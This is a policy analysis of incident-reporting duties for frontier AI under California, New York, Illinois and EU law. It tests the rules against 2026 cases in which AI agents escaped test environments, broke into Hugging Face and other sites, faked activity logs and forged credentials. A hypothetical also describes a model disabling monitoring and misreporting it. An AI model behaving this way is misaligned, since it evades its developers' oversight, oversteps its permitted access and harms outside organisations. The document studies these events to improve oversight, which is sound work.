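Neither the state laws nor the EU rules require a developer to publish its raw results, its test prompts or the runs that went wrong, or to report publicly on a model it never releases. Developers have sensible reasons to withhold some test material. Detailed questions about pathogens could help someone make one, and a test loses much of its value once its questions are online and later models can learn the answers. But without this material, outsiders can't check the company's interpretation of its results.

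Suppose a developer gives a model 50 practice networks to break into, with four attempts at each. The model breaks into 12 of the networks at least once, but succeeds in only 15 of the 200 attempts. From these results, the developer could report a success rate of 7.5 per cent, say that the model could break into 24 per cent of the networks, or write that it "does not reliably" carry out such attacks. The 24 per cent figure is closer to what a defender needs to know, because an attacker can usually try more than once. A reader who has only the third statement cannot work out either percentage.

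The raw logs also show why the model failed. Some of the 185 unsuccessful attempts might have ended because the practice network crashed or the model ran out of time. In others, the model might have refused to take part, which is evidence about its safeguards but not much about its skill, or it might have recognised that it was being tested and behaved differently. If the testers excluded faulty runs before calculating the score, readers need to know how many were excluded and who chose them.

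Testers can often get much better results from a model by giving it clearer instructions, better tools or more time, so a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough to find it. Readers who can see the prompts and tools can judge which is more likely. Under the Code, the AI Office can judge this too, because it receives samples and a description of the method. The state laws don't routinely give regulators anything about these tests beyond the public summaries.

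The largest gap in disclosure concerns models that are never released. A developer that trains a model and shelves it as too dangerous does not have to produce a transparency report or a Model Report. The public record therefore consists mostly of models that their developers judged safe enough to release, and it understates how often testing finds serious problems.

### Scoring the developers

The best-known independent measure of openness is the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies out of 100. Each indicator is a specific item of information that the company could disclose about its best-known model. The indicators cover how the company built the model, including its data and computing power, the model's abilities and risks, and what happens after release. Some companies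 provide the information themselves, and the researchers collect it for the others.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 13 companies in its December 2025 edition. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. Frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release.

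The fall from 58 to 40 does not by itself prove that companies became that much more secretive, because the researchers also changed many of the indicators and added companies they had not scored before, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The scores date from before California's law took effect, so they can serve only as a baseline for judging its results.

The index and the state laws cover different things, so a better score in later years would not necessarily be a result of the laws. A company could gain many points by publishing everything it knows about its training data and energy use, and still write a poor risk assessment. It could also get a low score despite meeting every duty in California. The largest gaps in public information, according to the index, are mostly in areas where the state laws don't require disclosure. Computing power is the most awkward omission because it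 determines whether a model is covered, yet no state requires developers to publish the figure.

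## What counts as a reportable incident

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only critical safety incidents, and most events meet that definition only after someone has died or been injured. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" also depends on harm, but it covers more kinds of harm and accepts a looser connection between the harm and the model. Most near misses, events that could have caused such harm but did not, fall outside both definitions.

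### California's four kinds of incident

In SB 53, the California Legislature defined a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

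Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, but the theft alone is not a critical safety incident under SB 53. It becomes one if it results in even a minor injury to one person. The law sets no time limit, so a theft in March could become reportable in October, when somebody uses the stolen model to hurt someone. The law is less clear about how closely the theft and the injury must be connected. If the thief sold the weights to a gang that used the model to plan an attack, the developer could argue that the injuries resulted from the gang's decisions and not from the theft.

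SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a second, slightly wider definition. It also counts unauthorised access to weights that results in property damage or loss, and the model doesn't have to be above the computing threshold. This definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects and doesn't add to what a company must report.

The bar is much higher for harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things:

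- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Under SB 53, the model need not be the only cause of the harm. The law excludes risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as a loss.

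It is unclear whether the harm itself has to pass these thresholds. Suppose a model helps a group make a nerve agent, and the group releases it in a station, injuring 12 people. On a narrow reading, no catastrophic risk materialised, because the law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 casualties. On a wider reading, the attack carried that risk, and the 12 injuries are harm that resulted from it. The narrow reading fits the word "materialization" better. If that reading is correct, the developer would not have to report the attack, since nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model.

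SB 53 does not define loss of control. The phrase plainly covers a model that copies itself to another company's servers and keeps running there. It is less clear whether it covers a model that keeps working for a few minutes after someone tells it to stop. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer whose model escaped from its test environment and deleted a hospital's records would have to report this if a patient was injured as a result, but not if the only harm was that the hospital spent a week restoring the files.

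Deception of the developer is the only kind of critical safety incident that requires no harm, but it has several other conditions. The model must have used deceptive techniques, so switching off a monitor and openly reporting it would probably not qualify. The target must be the developer, so lying to a customer is not enough. The model must also have used the deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

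Without the exclusion for evaluations, a developer might have to report every time a model lied in a test meant to find out whether it would. But the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. If a model falsified its own activity log during a test of hacking skill, which has a different purpose, the exclusion would probably not apply, and the developer would have to consider whether the event showed increased catastrophic risk. The exclusion also does not affect the other kinds of incident. If testers lost control of a model and it caused someone's death, the developer would have to report it, whatever the test was for.

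Under SB 53, the developer first judges whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, but the law does not specify a baseline for that comparison. The developer's latest risk assessment would be a sensible one. If the developer had assumed that its monitoring would catch a model tampering with records, and a model then did so unnoticed for a week, the risk is higher than the developer had thought. But a developer that had already expected such tampering could argue that it learned nothing new from the event, so a company with a more pessimistic assessment would have fewer events to report.

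### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), which codifies New York's definitions, lists the same four events in the same words, as does the Act on the Illinois General Assembly's website. The definitions of catastrophic risk also match, except for punctuation and how numbers are written. An event that counts in one state therefore counts in all three if each law covers the developer and the model.

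The states differ on how sure the developer must be that an incident occurred. In California, the duty to report begins when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, the developer need only know facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. If a developer suspects that a model deceived it but never confirms this, it may have to report the event in New York and Illinois but not in California.

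New York's original 2025 text covered far more. A copy on the legal database Counsel Stack defines a "safety incident" as a known case of critical harm, or an event that provides "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The law firm Willkie (2025) summarised the test in the same way. The event had to be one of the following:

- a frontier model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request
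- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a frontier model

The original version of the New York State Senate's text defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, so its casualty threshold was higher than the current one. But it would have required developers to report evidence that such harm had become more likely, even if no one had been injured. Of the four kinds of event in the amended text, only deception of the developer still has a test based on risk, and the original did not list it separately.

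Lawmakers gave up this breadth but secured a short deadline in the negotiations. Governor Hochul had proposed giving companies 15 days, as in California, and requiring a report only once an incident had definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The final law gives companies 72 hours and covers incidents they reasonably believe have occurred. New York's regulator should therefore learn of incidents sooner than California's, but the same four definitions limit what both learn.

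### The EU's serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

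Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents, and to report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 73 sets a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

Under the EU AI Act, one death is enough to make an event reportable, as it is under two of the state definitions, but serious harm to property or the environment can also be enough, even if no one is injured. The Act sets no monetary threshold for damage comparable to the $1 billion figure. It also refers to fundamental rights, which the state laws do not. If a company used a model to sort job applications and the model systematically rejected women, this could be a serious incident in the EU, but no developer would have to report it in California.

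*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) calls the EU definition somewhat ambiguous and notes that it combines safety and rights, which most reporting systems in other industries do not. Another difficulty is that the definition refers to an AI system, such as a chatbot, whereas Article 55 applies to the provider of the model inside it. The Code of Practice deals with this through a test of whether the signatory's model was involved in the events that led to the harm.

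The word "indirectly" means that a human decision can come between the model and the harm. The Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on high-risk systems gives the example of a doctor who relies on a system's wrong analysis of a medical image and harms the patient. Under the Code, a signatory must report if it has established, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model's involvement led to the harm.

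The state laws use stronger causal language. The model must "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, and a theft of weights must "result" in an injury. Neither the Act nor the Code explains how remote an indirect cause can be. If a model wrote faulty software for a water company, and an engineer cut off a city's supply by installing it untested, the model's provider would probably have to report its part in the event. The case for reporting would be weaker if several other companies had rewritten the software first.

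The Code goes beyond the Act's list of harms in one respect, by setting a reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including when someone steals a model's weights or the model itself copies them out. A company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that the Act requires it to report such a breach only if the breach leads to one of the listed harms. The Code also calls for data on near misses, but only as background to an actual serious incident.

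### Four invented cases

The table shows whether the developer would have to report each event, assuming that the model exceeds both computing thresholds and that all three state laws are in force.

| Event | Current state laws | New York's original text | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers copy a model's weights, and nobody suffers an injury | No | Yes, if it shows increased risk of critical harm | Yes for signatories of the Code; otherwise unclear |
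| A model disables monitoring during internal use and hides this | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes, if it shows increased risk of critical harm | No |
| A gang uses a model to defraud 40,000 people of $300 million | No | Doubtful | Probably |
| A model produces usable instructions for a pathogen in a test | No | Probably not | No |

The theft of the weights shows the clearest gap in the state laws. The developer cannot recall the copy, and the thieves can remove its safeguards or sell it. But the states do not require a report until someone is injured, and by then the best opportunity to prevent harm may have passed. This would be true even if the weights were worth more than $1 billion, because a catastrophic risk has to involve the model itself doing one of the listed things, and here the hackers took the weights.

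In the monitoring case, suppose an engineer asks a model to speed up a slow piece of software. The model finds that the company's activity log is causing the delay, switches it off, and writes in its summary that logging ran as normal. The false summary is deception of the developer, and it happened outside any test. The developer's duty in the three states depends on what else the model could access. If the model was working on an isolated computer, the company could reasonably conclude that catastrophic risk had not materially increased. That conclusion would be much harder to defend if the model had access to its own weights and the internet. In the EU, the event is not a serious incident because it led to none of the listed harms, though a signatory might have to update its Model Report.

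The fraud falls outside the state definition because it caused less than $1 billion in losses and because the gang was directing the model, so there was meaningful human oversight. If AI agents had run the fraud by themselves and taken $1.2 billion, the developer would still have to decide whether thousands of separate phone calls were a "single incident". Wei and Heim mention a $25.6 million scam in which the criminals used AI, and it would take 40 of that size to pass the threshold. In the EU, the gang's involvement would not break the causal link, but it is unclear from the Act whether to judge "serious harm to property" by the total loss or by the average of $7,500 per victim. The total seems the better measure of what the model made possible.

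The pathogen result may be the most important of the four for judging how dangerous the model is, but it is not an incident in any of these jurisdictions. The model did what the testers asked and did not deceive or harm anyone. The developer would have to include the result in a transparency report or Model Report only if it released the model.

### The argument for reporting near misses

The case for extending the duty to near misses has four premises:

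1. Near misses are much more common than harmful events.
2. They often have the same causes, so people can learn from them how to prevent harm.
3. Some of the possible harms are too severe to wait for.
4. Regulators will not reliably learn about near misses unless companies have to report them.

If all four are true, a law that covers only completed harm leaves out most of the useful evidence and collects the rest too late.

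The evidence for the first two premises comes mainly from other industries. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared the systems by seven features, including who sends and receives reports, whether reporting is compulsory and whether it covers near misses. In one hospital study they cite, about 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm, and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Neither figure comes from AI, and Wei and Heim say only that near misses may be similarly valuable if AI incidents follow a comparable pattern.

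Near misses and harmful events in AI may share causes. A model that hides its actions may do no damage only because it lacks access to anything valuable, and the same behavior could be disastrous with wider access. Wei and Heim cite research from other industries showing that reducing near misses can reduce harmful events. But some near misses result from faults in a particular test, such as a badly configured practice network, and these may reveal more about the test than about the model.

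The premise about severity is the strongest for frontier AI. Hospitals can learn from many small injuries, but a state that waits for 50 casualties will have few cases to learn from, and the first may do enormous harm. California's Legislature seems to have accepted this reasoning in part, since its findings describe incident reports as a way to inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A definition that mostly requires injuries serves that purpose poorly.

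GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation, offers recent evidence on whether regulators would learn about near misses anyway. The public learned of that year's break-ins by AI agents through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. How the companies use the agreement is unclear, and sharing information with each other doesn't by itself inform a regulator.

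GovAI recommends making near-miss reporting compulsory and including incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The state laws already cover internal use, and their reporting form has a question about it, so the main obstacle to reporting those incidents is the requirement of harm. An explicit rule on training would settle whether a model is covered before it has passed the computing threshold. A rule on evaluations could narrow or remove the exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception. In the EU, including internal use would clarify how the rules apply to models that a company uses internally and has not put on the market.

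### Volume, vagueness and candour

Near-miss reporting could overwhelm regulators. Wei and Heim accept that a system with too low a threshold can receive more reports than it can use. Aviation shows that a well-run system can handle a large number. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration, has received more than two million reports since 1975, or roughly 40,000 a year. But a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could attract more than 40,000 attempts at misuse in a single day. A law could avoid overloading regulators by requiring individual reports only of serious near misses and accepting totals for the rest.

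Vague definitions are a harder problem, because almost any failure "could have" caused harm in slightly different circumstances. Wei and Heim report that when rules were unclear about which safety defect records American car manufacturers had to hand over, the manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the same faults the regulator had identified. Precise rules can have gaps too. Some state laws exempted thefts of encrypted data from breach reporting, and companies did not report thefts in which the criminals had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

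This evidence counts against a general duty to report anything that might have been harmful. It also counts against the current wording, because a company could easily conclude that no incident "materially increased catastrophic risk" and report nothing. A better definition would name events that a developer can observe, such as someone copying the weights without authorisation, or a model entering another company's network or interfering with its own monitoring. New York's original text came close to such a definition, but it also required evidence of increased risk, which would have brought back some of the uncertainty.

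One objection is that people will hide or play down their mistakes if a report can lead to a fine. Wei and Heim find a consensus that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. In the aviation system, NASA removes identifying details from reports, and the regulator cannot use them to punish anyone, with certain exceptions. But such protection does not always persuade companies to take part. When the Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information, so a purely voluntary scheme for them could also attract few participants.

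Compulsory reporting has its own benefits. A study cited by Wei and Heim found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1 per cent where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the duty discouraged unsafe practices. To encourage candour when reporting is compulsory, GovAI proposes testing safe harbours, which protect companies from some consequences if they report early and honestly. This may be difficult to run. Wei and Heim find that few systems both encourage learning and hold companies accountable, because the two aims call for different designs. Illinois illustrates the difficulty, since its Attorney General receives the incident reports and can also seek penalties from the large developers that send them.

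GovAI's proposal also goes further than the nine industries, where reporting is generally compulsory for severe harm and voluntary for near misses. A narrower version would make reporting compulsory for a short list of serious near misses, including stolen weights and break-ins at other companies, and direct reports of other near misses to a confidential service run by a body that cannot impose fines. Companies would then have to report the events they have most reason to hide, and engineers could describe smaller failures without giving the Attorney General evidence against their employer.

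## The 2026 AI agent break-ins tested against the definitions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself over many steps. California's officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. Whether they were right depends on whether it counts as deception of the developer, the only kind of critical safety incident that requires no injury.

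### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software weaknesses. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full skill. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they reached the internet and looked for the test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that it never intended to release. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

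From 11 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained passwords and keys to other systems. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a report on the German technology site Hardwareluxx. No injuries were reported.

Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion. It went public on 16 July and told law enforcement, without yet knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The next day, OpenAI staff connected their agents' activity to the attack, and on 21 July OpenAI announced its involvement.

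OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble in late May, when one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this behavior was, and the tests resumed.

The details came out in stages. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its first announcement, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI (2026) disclosed there that the models had also entered four accounts on four other services. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, the same day METR and Redwood Research published their findings.

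### Did California's law require a report?

At a state Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither remark identifies which condition the attack failed to meet.

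Three of the law's four kinds of incident require injury or catastrophic harm. The attack caused neither, so it does not qualify under those three, even though the agents plainly escaped OpenAI's control. Only the fourth kind, deception of the developer, could apply, as *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) also concludes.

One argument for the state's view is that the law excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behavior. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, takes this position and describes the exclusion as explicit. OpenAI had told the models to defeat security measures and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. On this reading, a model that does so during such a test is doing roughly what the testers wanted.

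This stretches the wording, because the behavior in question is deceiving the developer to get around its controls, and ExploitGym measured hacking. A test that KQED describes at Anthropic comes closer to what the exclusion seems meant for. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message, and it did. Escape was the purpose of that test, whereas OpenAI wanted its models to stay inside. Some of the agents' misconduct also happened outside any evaluation, during training runs in May, when they began exchanging messages and reaching the internet.

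It is harder to tell whether the agents deceived OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena noted that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The models might simply have used every means available to solve the task. More evidence came out in August. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, and OpenAI's timeline records that agents forged administrator credentials on its internal systems on 13 July. A forged credential gets past a control by making the software accept a false identity, and a faked log can mislead the people who check it.

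A defender of the state's view could reply that the purpose of the fakery matters. If agents altered their logs to get a better score, they misled OpenAI about the test but weren't necessarily trying to defeat its monitoring. The forged credentials are harder to explain this way, because the agents used them to get past OpenAI's access controls. The defender could still object that fooling software is not deception "against the frontier developer", but a developer's controls consist largely of software.

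The deception must also show materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to satisfy. They argue that most improvements in a model's abilities make its actions potentially more harmful, and that an attack with no injuries and limited financial damage falls far short of mass casualties. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The agents did both, though the harm did not reach the scale in the definition. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote in July that it showed the models' hacking skills work in real-world settings. The company would therefore struggle to argue that the attack revealed no greater risk than it had assumed.

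Snow's answer was reasonable given the evidence public on 10 August. Since the reports of 26 August, the case for a duty to report looks somewhat stronger than the case against it. The exclusion probably does not apply, there is evidence of deception, and the agents' conduct was of a kind the law treats as potentially catastrophic. Still, a developer could reject any one of these points in good faith and not report. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires companies to establish, before they report, facts that the report should help to uncover.

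OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, criticised the threshold and also said it was unclear whether "anyone is actually complying" with the law.

The state might still have learned something about the attack from the confidential summaries of risks from internal use. If OpenAI reassessed catastrophic risk from internal use after July, it had to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary. But SB 53 is unclear on whether testing a model counts as internal use, and a summary need not describe the event that prompted the assessment.

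Other American laws would not have reliably filled the gap. In the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but OpenAI was privately owned in July. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information, but a company could do so without explaining what its AI model had done.

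### The same facts in New York and Illinois

If the attack happened again in July 2027, New York and Illinois would apply the same four definitions, so the result would again depend on deception and catastrophic risk. However, their regulators would not have to follow California's interpretation. A reasonable belief is enough to trigger the duty in both states, so a developer would have less room to wait for certainty.

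This could have changed the outcome at OpenAI. The alert of 19 July concerned unusual activity involving credentials, and by the next day the company knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Well before anyone finished examining the logs, it could have had a reasonable belief that the agents had deceived it. In late May, one team saw unauthorised internet access and messages between agents. This is weaker evidence of deception, because by itself it shows only that controls had failed.

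New York's law covers only models with a connection to the state, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI could argue that the law did not cover that model if no staff or computers in New York were involved in building or running it. GPT-5.6 Sol would be covered if New Yorkers could use it, so the state might receive a report about the model that played the smaller part in the attack. Illinois's incident duty has no such geographical limit.

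New York's original text would have fit the case much better, because the agents acted autonomously and OpenAI's technical controls failed. The disclosure duty would still have depended on evidence of increased risk, but not on deception.

### What OpenAI told the European Union

On 23 July, three days after OpenAI connected the attack to its agents, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the company had notified the Commission, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. He gave no details, so his statement does not show whether OpenAI filed a formal serious-incident report or sent a less formal notice.

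Later reporting is mixed on whether OpenAI formally reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, contrasts the attack, which OpenAI had reported to the AI Office, with another case in which it had filed no official report, which suggests a formal filing. But Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal questions. OpenAI could have done both. The safest conclusion is that OpenAI gave prompt notice, but the public record does not establish whether that notice was a formal filing.

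Even a formal report would not prove that the AI Act required one, since a company can report as a precaution. The main legal obstacle to a reporting duty is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank CEP, Küsters relies on this exemption and adds that the reporting duty is tied to market access. The research model was never on the market, and the attack began in an internal test.

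One reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that a Commission official told Euronews the Act can apply when a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. OpenAI never planned a real-world test, but the agents attacked another company's live systems. Another reply, from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, is that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe. Its provider therefore had duties under the Act, including reporting serious incidents.

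The second reply is simpler because it doesn't require a new interpretation of the exemption, although OpenAI could answer that it was testing a special configuration with fewer safeguards. The reply also wouldn't help in a future case involving only unreleased models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) similarly concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

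The attack would also have to count as a serious incident. It caused no known death or injury, and Hugging Face kept operating, so the most likely grounds are serious harm to property or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The second ground would depend on whether the private data included personal information about people in the EU. As a signatory of the Code of Practice, OpenAI also had five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A notice that arrived by 23 July met that deadline if the five days ran from the day OpenAI made the connection.

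### The other incidents

Anthropic's case is the most like the Hugging Face attack. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three in which its Claude models had entered the live systems of outside organisations. A configuration error had given the models internet access. The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic disclosed all three on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Next Web reports that none of them triggered SB 53.

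OpenAI's agents had also taken over DseWiki, a German collaborative website for software developers. Between 11 May and 2 July, they used it to store results and pass each other links and answers. Some also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Reuters linked the activity to OpenAI in early September, and the company confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters also found that OpenAI's leaders had known about the activity for weeks.

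OpenAI maintained that the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behavior, PYMNTS reports. SB 53 did not cover the episode, according to Mission Local, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the EU Code has no obvious deadline for reporting unintended behavior without demonstrable harm.

The Commission received an incident report about the website, as Regnier confirmed by 7 September. He would not say when it had arrived, so it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the case, but Regnier's confirmation is better evidence because he spoke on the record and two outlets quoted him. Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI failed to report the case before it became public.

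A third OpenAI case concerned RubyGems, an online software registry. On 11 September, independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the case but had received no official report. On 16 September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for disclosing incidents faster and described further cases of unintended behavior by its models.

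OpenAI disclosed another incident on 20 July, the day before it announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. An unreleased model had escaped its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and OpenAI had paused it. This incident involved no break-in at another company, so it is closer to a near miss.

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Meta also disclosed that one of its systems had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation. SB 53 did not require this disclosure. Google's case, which involved its Gemini model, dates from May. In late July, KQED wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures, so Google had apparently not yet disclosed its case.

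An AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The government did not learn of this until 10 September. Health insurance records can be highly sensitive, but the American state laws do not count a privacy breach as an injury, however many patients it affects.

### From event to disclosure

The table shows the time from the start of each event to its disclosure. It gives a range where only the month of the event is known. The last column covers only SB 53 and the EU AI Act, because the New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force.

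| Case | Date of event | Date of disclosure | Days between | Who disclosed it | Did SB 53 or the AI Act require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 11 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 5; 10 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | SB 53: no, according to the state, but disputable. AI Act: disputed |
| OpenAI: post to GitHub | Before 20 July | 20 July | Unclear | OpenAI | Probably neither |
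| OpenAI: German website | 11 May to 2 July | 5 September | 117 | Outside researchers and Reuters; OpenAI confirmed | SB 53: no. AI Act: unclear, but OpenAI filed a report |
| OpenAI: RubyGems | May | 11 September | 103 to 133 | Outside researchers | SB 53: probably not. AI Act: unclear |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 30 July | 91 to 120 for the earliest | Anthropic | SB 53: no. AI Act: disputed |
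| Meta: outside organisation | Before early August | Around the end of July | Unclear | Meta | SB 53: no. AI Act: unclear |
| Google: Gemini | May | Apparently after late July | At least 7 weeks | Not Google by late July | SB 53: only if it involved injury or qualifying deception. AI Act: unclear |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, to the government | 84 | Notice to the government | SB 53: only if it involved injury or qualifying deception. AI Act: probably not |

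None of these events was clearly reportable under either law. As late as the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) noted that companies decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

The gap was shortest for Hugging Face, the only victim known to have detected the intrusion and announced it. Its security team was watching its systems, while the German website had been dormant. When the victim doesn't notice, disclosure depends on the developer reviewing its records or on outsiders finding traces online, which took about three months or more in these cases. A duty that starts when the developer discovers an incident could shorten only the delay after discovery. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after making the connection, but it said nothing publicly about the German website for weeks after its leaders knew.

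The table cannot show how often agents break into other systems, because it contains only the cases that became known. Anthropic found three in more than 140,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000, but that rate covers only one company's tests and the failures its reviewers could recognise. A company that never examined its logs would have nothing to disclose and would look safer than Anthropic. KQED similarly notes that the silence of xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers in July did not mean they had had no incidents.

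Confidential reports are also missing. A developer could have told a regulator about an event that the public has never heard of. For example, the report on the German website became known only because a spokesman confirmed it.

The delays in the table are probably also shorter than is typical, because the only recent break-ins that are public so far are those that were disclosed quickly. A break-in from October 2026 that takes six months to surface will not become public until April 2027. For the same reason, the absence of any event after July is only weak evidence that the break-ins stopped.

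## Deadlines, recipients and contents of incident reports

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California, and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The EU's Code of Practice allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm, and requires follow-up reports until the company has dealt with the problem. These periods start at different moments, so comparing only their lengths can be misleading.

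### Deadlines and recipients in the three states

A frontier developer in California must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it, according to the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack. In New York, a developer must report to DIGIT in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois also sets a 72-hour deadline but uses only the reasonable-belief test, and it requires reports to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Neither 72-hour rule makes an exception for weekends, so a company that learns such facts on a Friday evening should plan to report by Monday evening.

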